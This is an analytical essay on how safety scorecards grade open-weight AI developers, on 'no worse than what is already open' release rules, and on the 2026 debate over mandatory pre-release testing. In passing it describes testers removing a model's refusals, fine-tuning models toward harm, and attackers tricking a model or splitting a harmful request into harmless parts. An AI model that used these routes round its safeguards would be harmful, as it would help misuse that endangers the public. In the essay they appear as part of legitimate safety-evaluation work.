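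### How the Safety Index works

The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. They used model cards, research papers, news reports and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Z.ai answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (readiness for AI that matches or surpasses people), governance, and information sharing.

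Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains that suited their expertise, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

The published letters hide some detail. Meta's domain grades were D+, D-, C-, F, D+ and D+, which convert to:

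(1.3 + 0.7 + 1.7 + 0 + 1.3 + 1.3) ÷ 6 = 1.05

Meta's actual score was 1.32, apparently because the institute rounds each domain's average down to the next letter. OpenAI's 2.28 fell just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its grade in the index's main table is a C, although C+ appears in one line of the text.

The institute has published four editions. The table shows the overall grades of companies that have released open weights, with the latest scores in brackets.

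| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google | D+ | C- | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | – | – | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped by 0.03. The institute also changes its indicators between editions. In 2026 it added an indicator on safety incidents and another on military use, neither of which concerns testing before release.

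Meta received its only F from the Future of Life Institute in December 2024, five months after publishing unusually detailed tests of its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes that assessment. Meta received its best grade in 2026, when the reviewers judged it on Muse Spark, whose weights it has kept private.

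### How a developer gets credit for outside testing

One of the six risk assessment indicators covers external safety testing before deployment. The institute records who tested the model, how much access they had and for how long, whether the company paid them, and whether they could publish freely. The reviewers consider this indicator when they grade the whole domain, but don't score it separately.

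| Developer and model | Outside testers | Fullest access | Weaknesses on record | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Five named organisations, including CAISI and UK AISI | No refusal training or filters | Testing finished after wide use inside the company | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters off | Google published only its own summary | C+ |
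| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight named organisations | No refusal training or filters | Financial ties and publication rights not stated | D+ |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | – | Z.ai says it commissioned no such tests | F |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | – | – | F |

OpenAI both gained and lost credit on the same indicator. It gave testers between two and three weeks with a version of the model that had its refusals removed, and CAISI and UK AISI had no financial ties to the company. But OpenAI's staff had already been using the model widely before the outside testers finished, and testers needed the company's approval to publish their findings before release.

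A developer with no outside testers is very unlikely to score well in this domain. In the institute's guide for reviewers, a D means weak assessments with "no external review" and an F means no credible assessment.

The entries also depend on what companies choose to say. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, Z.ai reported that CAICT, the Chinese government research institute, had tested its models with deep access and freedom to publish. In the edition six months later, Z.ai said that it had commissioned no outside tests before deployment. Z.ai may have stopped or read the question differently. Between the same two editions, Meta's entry improved from "Not Mentioned" for Llama 4, its open-weight flagship, to a list of eight testers for Muse Spark, the closed flagship that followed.

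DeepSeek commissioned an assessment from Concordia AI, but it came out about three months after DeepSeek published the weights, so it would probably add little to the company's score on this indicator. DeepSeek might still get some credit on other indicators for the disclosure.

### What the index misses about open weights

The reviewers grade each company's flagship model, so they can overlook a company's best work on open weights. All nine companies are marked "Not Mentioned" on the indicator for whether outside experts reviewed their own tests of dangerous abilities, yet OpenAI had three outside parties review such a test for gpt-oss. Meta has no entry for human uplift trials, although it ran two on Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

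None of the 37 indicators specifically covers a worst-case fine-tuning test. The closest indicator covers elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's full ability. The institute lists fine-tuning as one such method, along with better prompts, tools and more computing time. A developer can also get credit for testing a version without refusals. But a company could satisfy the reviewers on this indicator without running a test like OpenAI's, in which it trained gpt-oss toward harm.

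The index counts open weights both for and against companies in its current harms domain. One indicator covers whether companies stop people from fine-tuning away a model's safeguards. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral released their flagships' weights with "no tamper-resistant safeguards", according to their entries. Companies get credit under a privacy indicator for weights that customers can run on their own machines. Reviewers choose their own weightings and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether publishing weights raised or lowered a company's grade overall.

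Testing before release also makes up a small part of the overall score. If the reviewers gave every indicator in a domain equal weight, external testing would count for a sixth of a sixth, or about 3%. A company's whistleblower policy would count for more, because three of the four governance indicators cover it. This weighting makes sense for judging a whole company, but readers can learn little from the overall grade about whether a particular model was safe to publish. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

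### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' stated plans for managing risk. Its first ratings, in October 2024, covered Meta and Mistral among others, and it called both companies' risk management "very weak". SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, wanted the ratings to set a clear standard for the industry, according to Chow's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*.

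By July 2025 SaferAI was scoring companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that a company gets 0% on a criterion its framework doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary measures. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, which SaferAI still rated as weak. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 22%, Google 20% and xAI 18%.

Google scored lower than in 2024, and Campos said the company did good safety research but made few firm commitments. This shows a limit of the method, since a company that tests carefully but promises little can score below one that promises a lot. The ratings are also out of date for Meta, which has since promised to run worst-case fine-tuning tests when it considers publishing weights. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

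SaferAI's researchers also applied the 65 criteria to all twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit, including Microsoft's and NVIDIA's. That study, which produced the low median score mentioned earlier, is the closest thing to a graded tracker of the Seoul commitments. METR lists the companies that have published frameworks but doesn't grade them. The Safety Index has an indicator for the commitments, and its reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for signing them even though it has no framework.

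### Stanford's transparency scores

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other American universities score companies on 100 indicators of what the companies disclose about how they build a model, how it works and how people use it. The highest scores in the first edition, in 2023, ranged from 47 to 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

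| Developer | May 2024 | December 2025 | Model scored in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Granite 3.3 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Gemini 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | o3 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | R1 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Llama 4 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Qwen 3 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Medium 3 |
| Microsoft | 62 | – | – |

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Some of the fall may be because the researchers added indicators and made others harder to meet, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. But IBM gained 31 points under the new criteria, so a company could still score well by disclosing more.

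Publishing weights did not make companies transparent about other things. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were scored on open-weight models, and all three fell below the average. Mistral scored 18 points for Medium 3, a hosted model whose weights it had not published, so that score isn't direct evidence about its open releases.

Some companies also helped the researchers more than others. IBM, Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own reports, while the researchers prepared those for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A company that doesn't take part may lose points because the researchers miss information it has published.

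A high transparency score doesn't mean a model is safe. IBM scored highest by a wide margin, yet its published precautions for Granite mainly concern harmful content and management procedures, not dangerous abilities.

### Do the scorecards agree?

The Safety Index and the transparency index both came out in December 2025, and they have seven companies in common:

| Company | Safety Index rank | Transparency rank |
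|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 |
| Google | 3 | 2 |
| xAI | 4 | 7 |
| Meta | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 7 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relationship. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 16, so for seven companies:

1 − (6 × 16) ÷ (7 × (7² − 1)) ≈ 0.71

The two rankings are fairly similar, and xAI accounts for more than half of the disagreement between them. But seven companies are too few to conclude much from, and DeepSeek scored only one point higher than Meta on transparency.

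SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google, while the other two scorecards put Google ahead. All three rated Mistral near the bottom. Their agreement on Mistral is weaker evidence than it seems, because each group relies heavily on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute also takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and uses SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers decide the grades.

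#### Who has no grade

None of these scorecards appears to have rated Moonshot, MiniMax, the Allen Institute or Thinking Machines. This leaves out some of the most relevant precautions of 2026, including Moonshot's removal of hacking data and Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study. The Safety Index has also never graded Microsoft, NVIDIA or IBM.

The institute chose its nine companies mainly by how well their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, in April 2026, and by whether they were still investing in leading models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it in for one more edition. A developer can therefore publish a strong open-weight model months before the index grades the company, or drop out of the index while people are still downloading its models.

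### Mistral's objection, and the raters' own interests

Mistral told Axios that the Safety Index penalises open-source efforts like its own. The company argued that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

Mistral has a point about the fine-tuning indicator, which any company that publishes its flagship's weights will find hard to satisfy. But this doesn't explain why Mistral came last. Z.ai also publishes its flagship's weights, and it got a C- for current harms where Mistral got an F. Mistral's model did much worse on the refusal tests that the reviewers saw:

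| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Scores on both tests range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A company that releases open weights can still test for dangerous abilities and publish the results, so Mistral's F for risk assessment would not be excused even if it leaves refusals to its customers on purpose. However, the grade predates October 2026, when Mistral gave outside security specialists early access to Large 4.

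The institute does not appear to have answered Mistral directly, but it acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules to be fairer to Chinese companies, which face more state regulation and make fewer voluntary promises.

The institute also campaigns against what it considers extreme risks from AI. Its chair, Max Tegmark, has criticised AI companies for "lobbying against binding safety standards", as The American Bazaar reported in December 2025. The institute's largest donation came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Elon Musk, whose company xAI it grades, gave it $10 million in 2015. Axios notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

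Some indicators reflect these aims. Companies can get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Neither indicator measures how carefully a company tests its models. They are two of the ten indicators for information sharing, so they can't have much effect on the overall grade.

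SaferAI also wants to change what companies do. Its stated aims, as reproduced in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, are to improve risk management and make developers more accountable. The Stanford team has its own possible conflict of interest, because one of its lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose this in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and say that the scores were final before Klyman started and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's work.

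### Have developers changed in response?

The Future of Life Institute says it publishes the grades partly to put reputational pressure on companies. The best evidence that such pressure can work comes from the transparency index. The eight developers that the Stanford team scored in both October 2023 and May 2024 gained 19 points on average, and the researchers attributed part of the gain to the index. Many companies released new information specifically for the second edition. But in 2025, on harder questions, Meta and OpenAI scored lower than in 2023, and Google scored only one point higher.

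Tegmark told Axios that the Safety Index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and cited the number that now answer its survey. Five companies answered in December 2025 and five in July 2026, with Meta replacing xAI. Answering a survey is much easier than delaying a release or paying for a new test. Over the same period, the reviewers found that OpenAI, Google and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

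No open-weight developer is known to have credited a scorecard for a change in how it tests or releases models. In July 2026 the institute recommended that DeepSeek publish a safety framework, and DeepSeek posted its policy five months later. Mistral arranged outside testing of Large 4 three months after coming last. The grades may have contributed in both cases, but other explanations are plausible. DeepSeek took its red lines from a Chinese framework that Concordia AI helped write, and Mistral had faced possible European fines since August.

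## Is "no worse than what is already open" a sound rule for release?

The rule is sound for a model that is weaker in every dangerous skill, and no easier to use, than one people can already download. It is much less sound for a model slightly stronger than the best open one, because small gains over successive releases can add up to a large one.

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek all compare new models with existing open ones, but they apply the comparison differently. OpenAI published gpt-oss although it accepted that the model might add a small amount of biological ability. Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling would add "material" risk. DeepSeek's policy is stricter because a model can pass on a standard evaluation alone only if it scores below the strongest open-weight model.

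### Where the idea comes from

All three companies rely on the idea of marginal risk. An early policy brief urged people to judge open models against closed models or older technologies, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this into a method with six steps, which they adapted from computer security:

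1. Threat: describe the misuse, who would attempt it and what resources they have.
2. Existing risk: establish how serious the problem is without open models.
3. Existing defences: identify what already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Added risk: gather evidence of what open models change, given the existing risk and defences.
5. New defences: ask how easily society could protect itself against the added risk, perhaps with the help of open models.
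6. Uncertainty: state the assumptions behind the analysis.

The researchers applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the added risk of sexualised pictures made without the subject's consent to be considerable, because open image models had made such pictures of real people much easier to create and plausible defences looked weak. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. In this second case, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, which is much less certain now that open-weight models can write working exploits.

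Developers usually use a narrower version of this method, in which they compare test scores. This provides some of the evidence for the fourth step but little evidence about defences. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated scores as the only factor in the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

Kapoor and colleagues also caution that their framework is not a complete basis for release decisions. It provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of. A developer that publishes a model because its marginal risk is low is therefore relying partly on its own judgement.

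### Three baselines

Marginal risk depends on what the developer compares the model with.

| Baseline | What the comparison estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | What the model adds to what people can do without AI | Meta's 2024 weapons study |
| Strongest open-weight model | What the release adds to what people can already download | Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling |
| Leading closed model | Whether the release makes an ability freely available that only hosted services offered before | OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 |

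A model can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. Llama 3.1 405B gave Meta's volunteers no significant advantage over internet access alone, but it was the strongest open-weight model at the time, so it might have failed a comparison with other open models. In Concordia AI's assessment, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 trailed the best open-weight models but might still help with laboratory troubleshooting, so it might not pass a comparison with web search.

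On SecureBio's biology tests, the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, a closed model, and better than DeepSeek R1, an open one. The release therefore looked like an advance only when compared with R1.

A comparison with closed models can make an open release look safer than it is, because the developer of a closed model can monitor users and block them. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these controls work, since a closed model's abilities are already partly available if attackers can easily get around them. Wallace and colleagues similarly assumed that attackers could get around refusals when they tested o3 with its refusals removed, to represent an attacker who tricks the model or splits a harmful request into harmless parts.

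Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines by whether they include modern AI. A pre-AI baseline might be the technology of 2023 or earlier, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers used the two inconsistently. Meta has switched twice, from a pre-AI baseline in its 2024 weapons study to a post-AI one in its 2025 framework, then back to a pre-AI one in its current framework.

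A post-AI baseline is better for estimating what one release will change, but a developer that uses only this baseline can miss a gradual increase in danger. A pre-AI baseline is better for estimating how much danger AI has added overall, though using it alone may lead a developer to withhold a model whose release would make no difference.

### The case for the rule

If a model adds nothing to what attackers can already download, withholding it protects nobody, because attackers will use the other model. Withholding it also hurts hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own machines, and researchers who need a model that its developer can't change or retire. Tse and colleagues agree that a model which only repeats cheap, accessible abilities adds minimal risk.

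Comparing models is also easier than estimating total risk. Nobody has good data on how often an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe, but a developer can give two models the same test. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) make this point and call marginal risk a generally sensible approach, but they are much more doubtful about using competitors' models as the baseline.

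Williams and colleagues mention a similar principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. The comparison with open weights is imperfect because a new train often replaces an older one, whereas a new open-weight model is added to the ones people have already downloaded. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

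### How small steps add up

Suppose that developers may publish any model that scores at most three points higher than the strongest existing open-weight model on a test of some dangerous ability. The strongest one scores 50 at first, and developers then release six more, each scoring three points higher than the one before. These numbers are invented.

| Release | Score | Three-point rule alone | Three-point rule with a ceiling of 60 | Only models below the current best |
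|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | Published | Published | Withheld |
| 2 | 56 | Published | Published | Withheld |
| 3 | 59 | Published | Published | Withheld |
| 4 | 62 | Published | Withheld | Withheld |
| 5 | 65 | Published | Withheld | Withheld |
| 6 | 68 | Published | Withheld | Withheld |
| Strongest open model at the end | | 68 | 59 | 50 |

Under the three-point rule alone, the available ability has risen by 18 points, even though each developer can truthfully say that its model added little and no single developer decided to allow an increase that large.

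Real tests might not detect such small steps. Three percentage points on a 52-question test, the size of OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, is about one and a half questions. Six developers in turn could each report a score within the margin of error of the previous model's, and only a comparison of the first model with the last would show a clear rise.

A fixed ceiling of 60 stops the rise at 59. Developers could set the same limit with a frozen baseline, by measuring every model against the original 50 and allowing a total increase of ten points.

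The strictest rule, which allows only models below the current best, prevents any rise in that ability. But it also blocks the first model, which may be harmless, and keeps open-weight models from ever improving in that ability. A ceiling allows progress up to the point where it becomes dangerous, but someone has to work out where that point is, and in 2025 Meta thought this was not yet possible.

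Test scores also don't measure harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% increase in heart attack deaths kills far more people than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths. Similarly, a rise from 59 to 62 might matter more than all the earlier rises if it lets novices complete an attack for the first time.

Several groups have raised the problem of accumulated risk. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* argued that companies or regulators should set a stable limit on tolerable risk before considering marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still used inconsistent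 baselines, which makes it easier for the total risk to grow unnoticed.

### The least careful developer sets the baseline

A careful developer that uses the strongest open model as its baseline partly depends on the judgement of whoever published that model. OpenAI's case for gpt-oss relied on comparisons with Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, whose developers had published little or nothing about safety. OpenAI tested what both models could do, but it had no evidence that publishing them had been safe.

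Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's approach as "based on a moving target". It reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Those models could become the baseline for the next developer.

Williams and colleagues warn that a single careless developer could lead many others to lower their standards at once. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had indicated that they might take competitors' models into account. Google wrote in its February 2025 framework that adopting its precautions might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but still allowed for weaker security if similar models were already available with less protection.

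Developers could go further and count models they expect competitors to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Williams and colleagues also object that a company may overestimate a competitor's abilities and relax its own precautions by mistake. This is a serious problem when the competitor's model is closed, but less so when it is open, because anyone with enough computing power can download and test it. Underestimating a competitor is less dangerous. OpenAI probably underestimated the rivals of gpt-oss, but this only made its own model look like a larger advance.

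### Ease of use

Two models with the same score can carry different risks if one is much easier to run. Kimi K3 needs dozens of AI chips. If a developer compressed its hacking ability into a model that runs on a laptop, the new model would pass the comparison with K3, but far more people could use that ability. Wallace and colleagues list ease of running, ease of fine-tuning and the rate of false statements among the factors that their scores didn't capture.

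The number of users matters even when nobody intends harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of harmful health advice, which is likely to cause more damage as more people use a model. They also note that attackers can combine models with different strengths. A new model that is average overall might supply a skill that an existing model lacks.

Kapoor and colleagues' method can account for these differences because it begins with the attacker's resources. A developer that compares the best scores will miss them unless it separately considers who could use the model.

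### How the developers deal with these problems

OpenAI compares a model with existing open models and also requires it to stay below its High threshold, which works like the ceiling in the example. Wallace and colleagues write that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise reach a dangerous level without a clear jump at any one release. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach High.

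Outsiders can't see exactly where OpenAI's ceiling for biology lies, and the company can relax its rules for models above that ceiling. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI promises to do this only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't meaningfully increase, to acknowledge the change publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer. The last promise would be hard to keep for published weights, because anyone can remove the safeguards from them.

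程 reports that DeepSeek's policy requires evaluators to record each release's contribution to cumulative risk. In the example, the entry for the sixth model would show a rise of 18 points instead of three if DeepSeek counted from the original 50. The record alone wouldn't stop the release. But all six models would match or exceed the strongest open model, so each would also need a red-line analysis, which could act as a ceiling.

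The policy is weaker if a less careful competitor publishes first. If another company published a model scoring 70, all six models would score below the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek could publish them without a red-line analysis. This may be reasonable, since the greater danger would already be public, but DeepSeek's strictest checks would then apply only when no competitor has already published a more dangerous model.

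The same difficulty affects any ceiling that one developer adopts alone. Once a competitor has exceeded it, a developer that still respects it gives up the benefits of release while protecting few people, but one that abandons it lets the least careful developer set the limit. A ceiling therefore works best if every developer able to exceed it accepts the same one.

Thinking Machines comes closest to Kapoor and colleagues' full method. It says that finding a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient", and it also considers whether the model would be easier to customise or use. It then considers whether defenders are ready, for example whether organisations can patch their systems early and detect attacks in progress. The company wants to release models in stages so that defenders can work with them first.

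This approach allows a developer to withhold a model now and publish it later, when defences have improved. A developer can't withdraw open weights after publishing them, so when a test can't distinguish a small advance from none, an unnecessary wait for better evidence is easier to correct than a mistaken release. But Thinking Machines has not published criteria for deciding when defenders are ready, so outsiders can't check whether its additional questions would ever change a release decision.

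## Does the record show that mandates are unnecessary?

The record doesn't show that mandates are unnecessary, but it doesn't show that they would work either. Several developers took demanding precautions that no law required. But only six of fourteen leading open-weight developers have reported testing a model for a dangerous ability before publishing its weights. An American mandate would have had little direct control over the Chinese releases that most worried its supporters.

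### The debate in 2026

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, some US officials considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, IBM and Mistral. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

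Anthropic had not signed the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on the company's website. He also opposed banning Chinese models, partly because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them. But he wanted compulsory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological risk and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). In June he had argued that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if it failed to meet high safety standards, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*. Nobody can reverse the release of open weights, so only the power to block would matter for these models.

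Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, and many of the letter's signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models.

OpenAI signed the letter and then, in September, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, including evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). These positions are compatible, because a law can require a test without prohibiting open weights. The letter doesn't specify whether a compulsory test would count as a premature restriction. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* takes a similar middle position, proposing that any model, Chinese or American, be required to pass safety tests before companies can offer it on the US market.

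Others reject compulsory testing altogether. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) that mandatory tests would favour large companies, help China and quickly become obsolete as people modified the models.

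The exemption in that title comes from the White House's voluntary programme for examining models before release. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing people briefed on the programme, that it covers only closed models. It therefore leaves out open-weight models, for which a late test result is least useful. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at a meeting on 4 August that they might extend the programme to open-weight models.

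### What developers did without a mandate

Neither the open letter nor Oktenli's article cites a developer's pre-release test of an open-weight model, although such tests would strengthen their case. Several developers have chosen test methods that no law prescribed. OpenAI ran its worst-case fine-tuning test on gpt-oss when American law required no such test. Thinking Machines ran a similar one within a year, and Meta has promised to run one before publishing weights. Moonshot trained a second version of K3.1 Pro to measure the effect of removing hacking data.

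Staged release also spread quickly. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025, each from a different organisation, and found no mention of staged release. In 2026, Thinking Machines, Z.AI, Mistral and Moonshot all opened a model to outsiders before publishing its weights.

A supporter of voluntary practice could add that early laws might have required the wrong tests. For example, Meta's 2024 tests were good for their time, but the company reported no fine-tuning test. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules but a less convincing one to all mandates, because California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to consider modified versions of their models a year before OpenAI published its method.

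The improvements of 2026 also came while governments were threatening to act. In September, US Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty to design AI products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). They also wanted the government to be able to block some releases, with a role for the federal courts. Mistral already had legal duties in Europe, and Moonshot announced its data removal just after China proposed new export controls.

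If developers improved because they expected laws, the improvement is poor evidence that legislators can safely abandon mandates. The threat of a law may have been enough by itself, but it would stop working once developers believed that no law was coming.

### How uneven the record is

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, make the opposing case in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). They argue that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They also point out that outsiders can't check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, or whether the framework works.

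Their report came out on 30 July 2025, six days before OpenAI published gpt-oss and its fine-tuning results, so it could not include the best counterexample. But OpenAI's practice didn't become the norm. In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2 without safety results in its technical report, and Mistral released Large 3 without publishing any safety tests.

Reported precautions were similarly uneven across the ten models that Casper and colleagues studied. Developers described some safety-related selection of training data for six, but only gpt-oss came with a report on harmful fine-tuning. The researchers warn that developers may take precautions without mentioning them. They think companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open weights, but they don't conclude that governments should mandate such safeguards.

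It is hard to tell whether the missing information makes the industry look more careful than it is, or less. Developers with good results have more reason to publish, so published tests may overstate the industry's care. But a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing looks the same as one that doesn't test, so the record may also understate how much testing takes place.

Nationality explains only part of the difference. Only four of the eight American developers counted below reported testing an open-weight model for dangerous abilities before release. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did too, and it published a more informative comparison than most of them. These findings conflict with the claim in an August Just Security article that American developers test rigorously and document their work extensively, while Chinese developers do neither.

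### What the lack of known harm proves

Investigators have found little serious harm from open-weight language models, although the record for image models is much worse. This suggests only that a mandate covering the language models of 2024 and 2025 would probably have prevented little known harm.

The record contains much less evidence about newer models. Llama 3.1 405B failed at every exploit it attempted in Meta's ransomware simulation. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, and by 5 December 2026 its weights had been public for only a month. Most of the reassuring experience therefore comes from models that couldn't have done much damage. Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake".

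The main weakness in the letter's call to tie protections to demonstrated harms is that developers can't recall open weights, so lessons from those harms can improve only later releases.

No test is known to have stopped an open-weight release, but this is weak evidence for or against mandates. To interpret it, outsiders would need to see what a developer did after a model exceeded a limit the developer had set beforehand, and no such case is public. In the closest case, Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking and removed training data, but still published the model.

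### Would a national law reach the right developers?

Even a high average standard can leave a substantial risk, because one careless release is enough to make a dangerous model available everywhere. Suppose that each of fourteen developers has a 5% chance of publishing a dangerous model without adequate testing over some period, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

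1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

Eight of the fourteen are American. The table shows how much a perfectly effective American law would help under two sets of invented assumptions.

| Chance of a careless release by each developer | Chance of at least one, without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| 5% everywhere | 51% | 26% |
| 1% for the eight American developers, 10% for the other six | 51% | 47% |

The law halves the risk if carelessness is evenly spread, but it achieves very little if most of the careless developers are abroad. The truth is probably in between. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, also found at least seven Chinese developers releasing highly capable open-weight systems, more than the five counted here.

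Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the White House's voluntary programme was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A compulsory programme, however, could stop American companies from hosting or selling an untested model. Moonshot, K3's developer, might then submit its models for testing to keep that market, since K3's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate an agreement with it.

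A criminal could still download the weights from a site outside the United States. Amodei's objection to banning Chinese models therefore applies to a national testing law too. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

#### The cost to developers

Oktenli argues that large companies can absorb months of legal and compliance costs, while smaller American developers can't. Thinking Machines is a partial counterexample, because it arranged four outside testers and a fine-tuning study for its first model. But it was a well-funded start-up, and a voluntary test doesn't involve the legal work of proving compliance, so its experience is weak evidence of what a university or a small company could afford. Amodei's exemption for less capable models would help many such developers.

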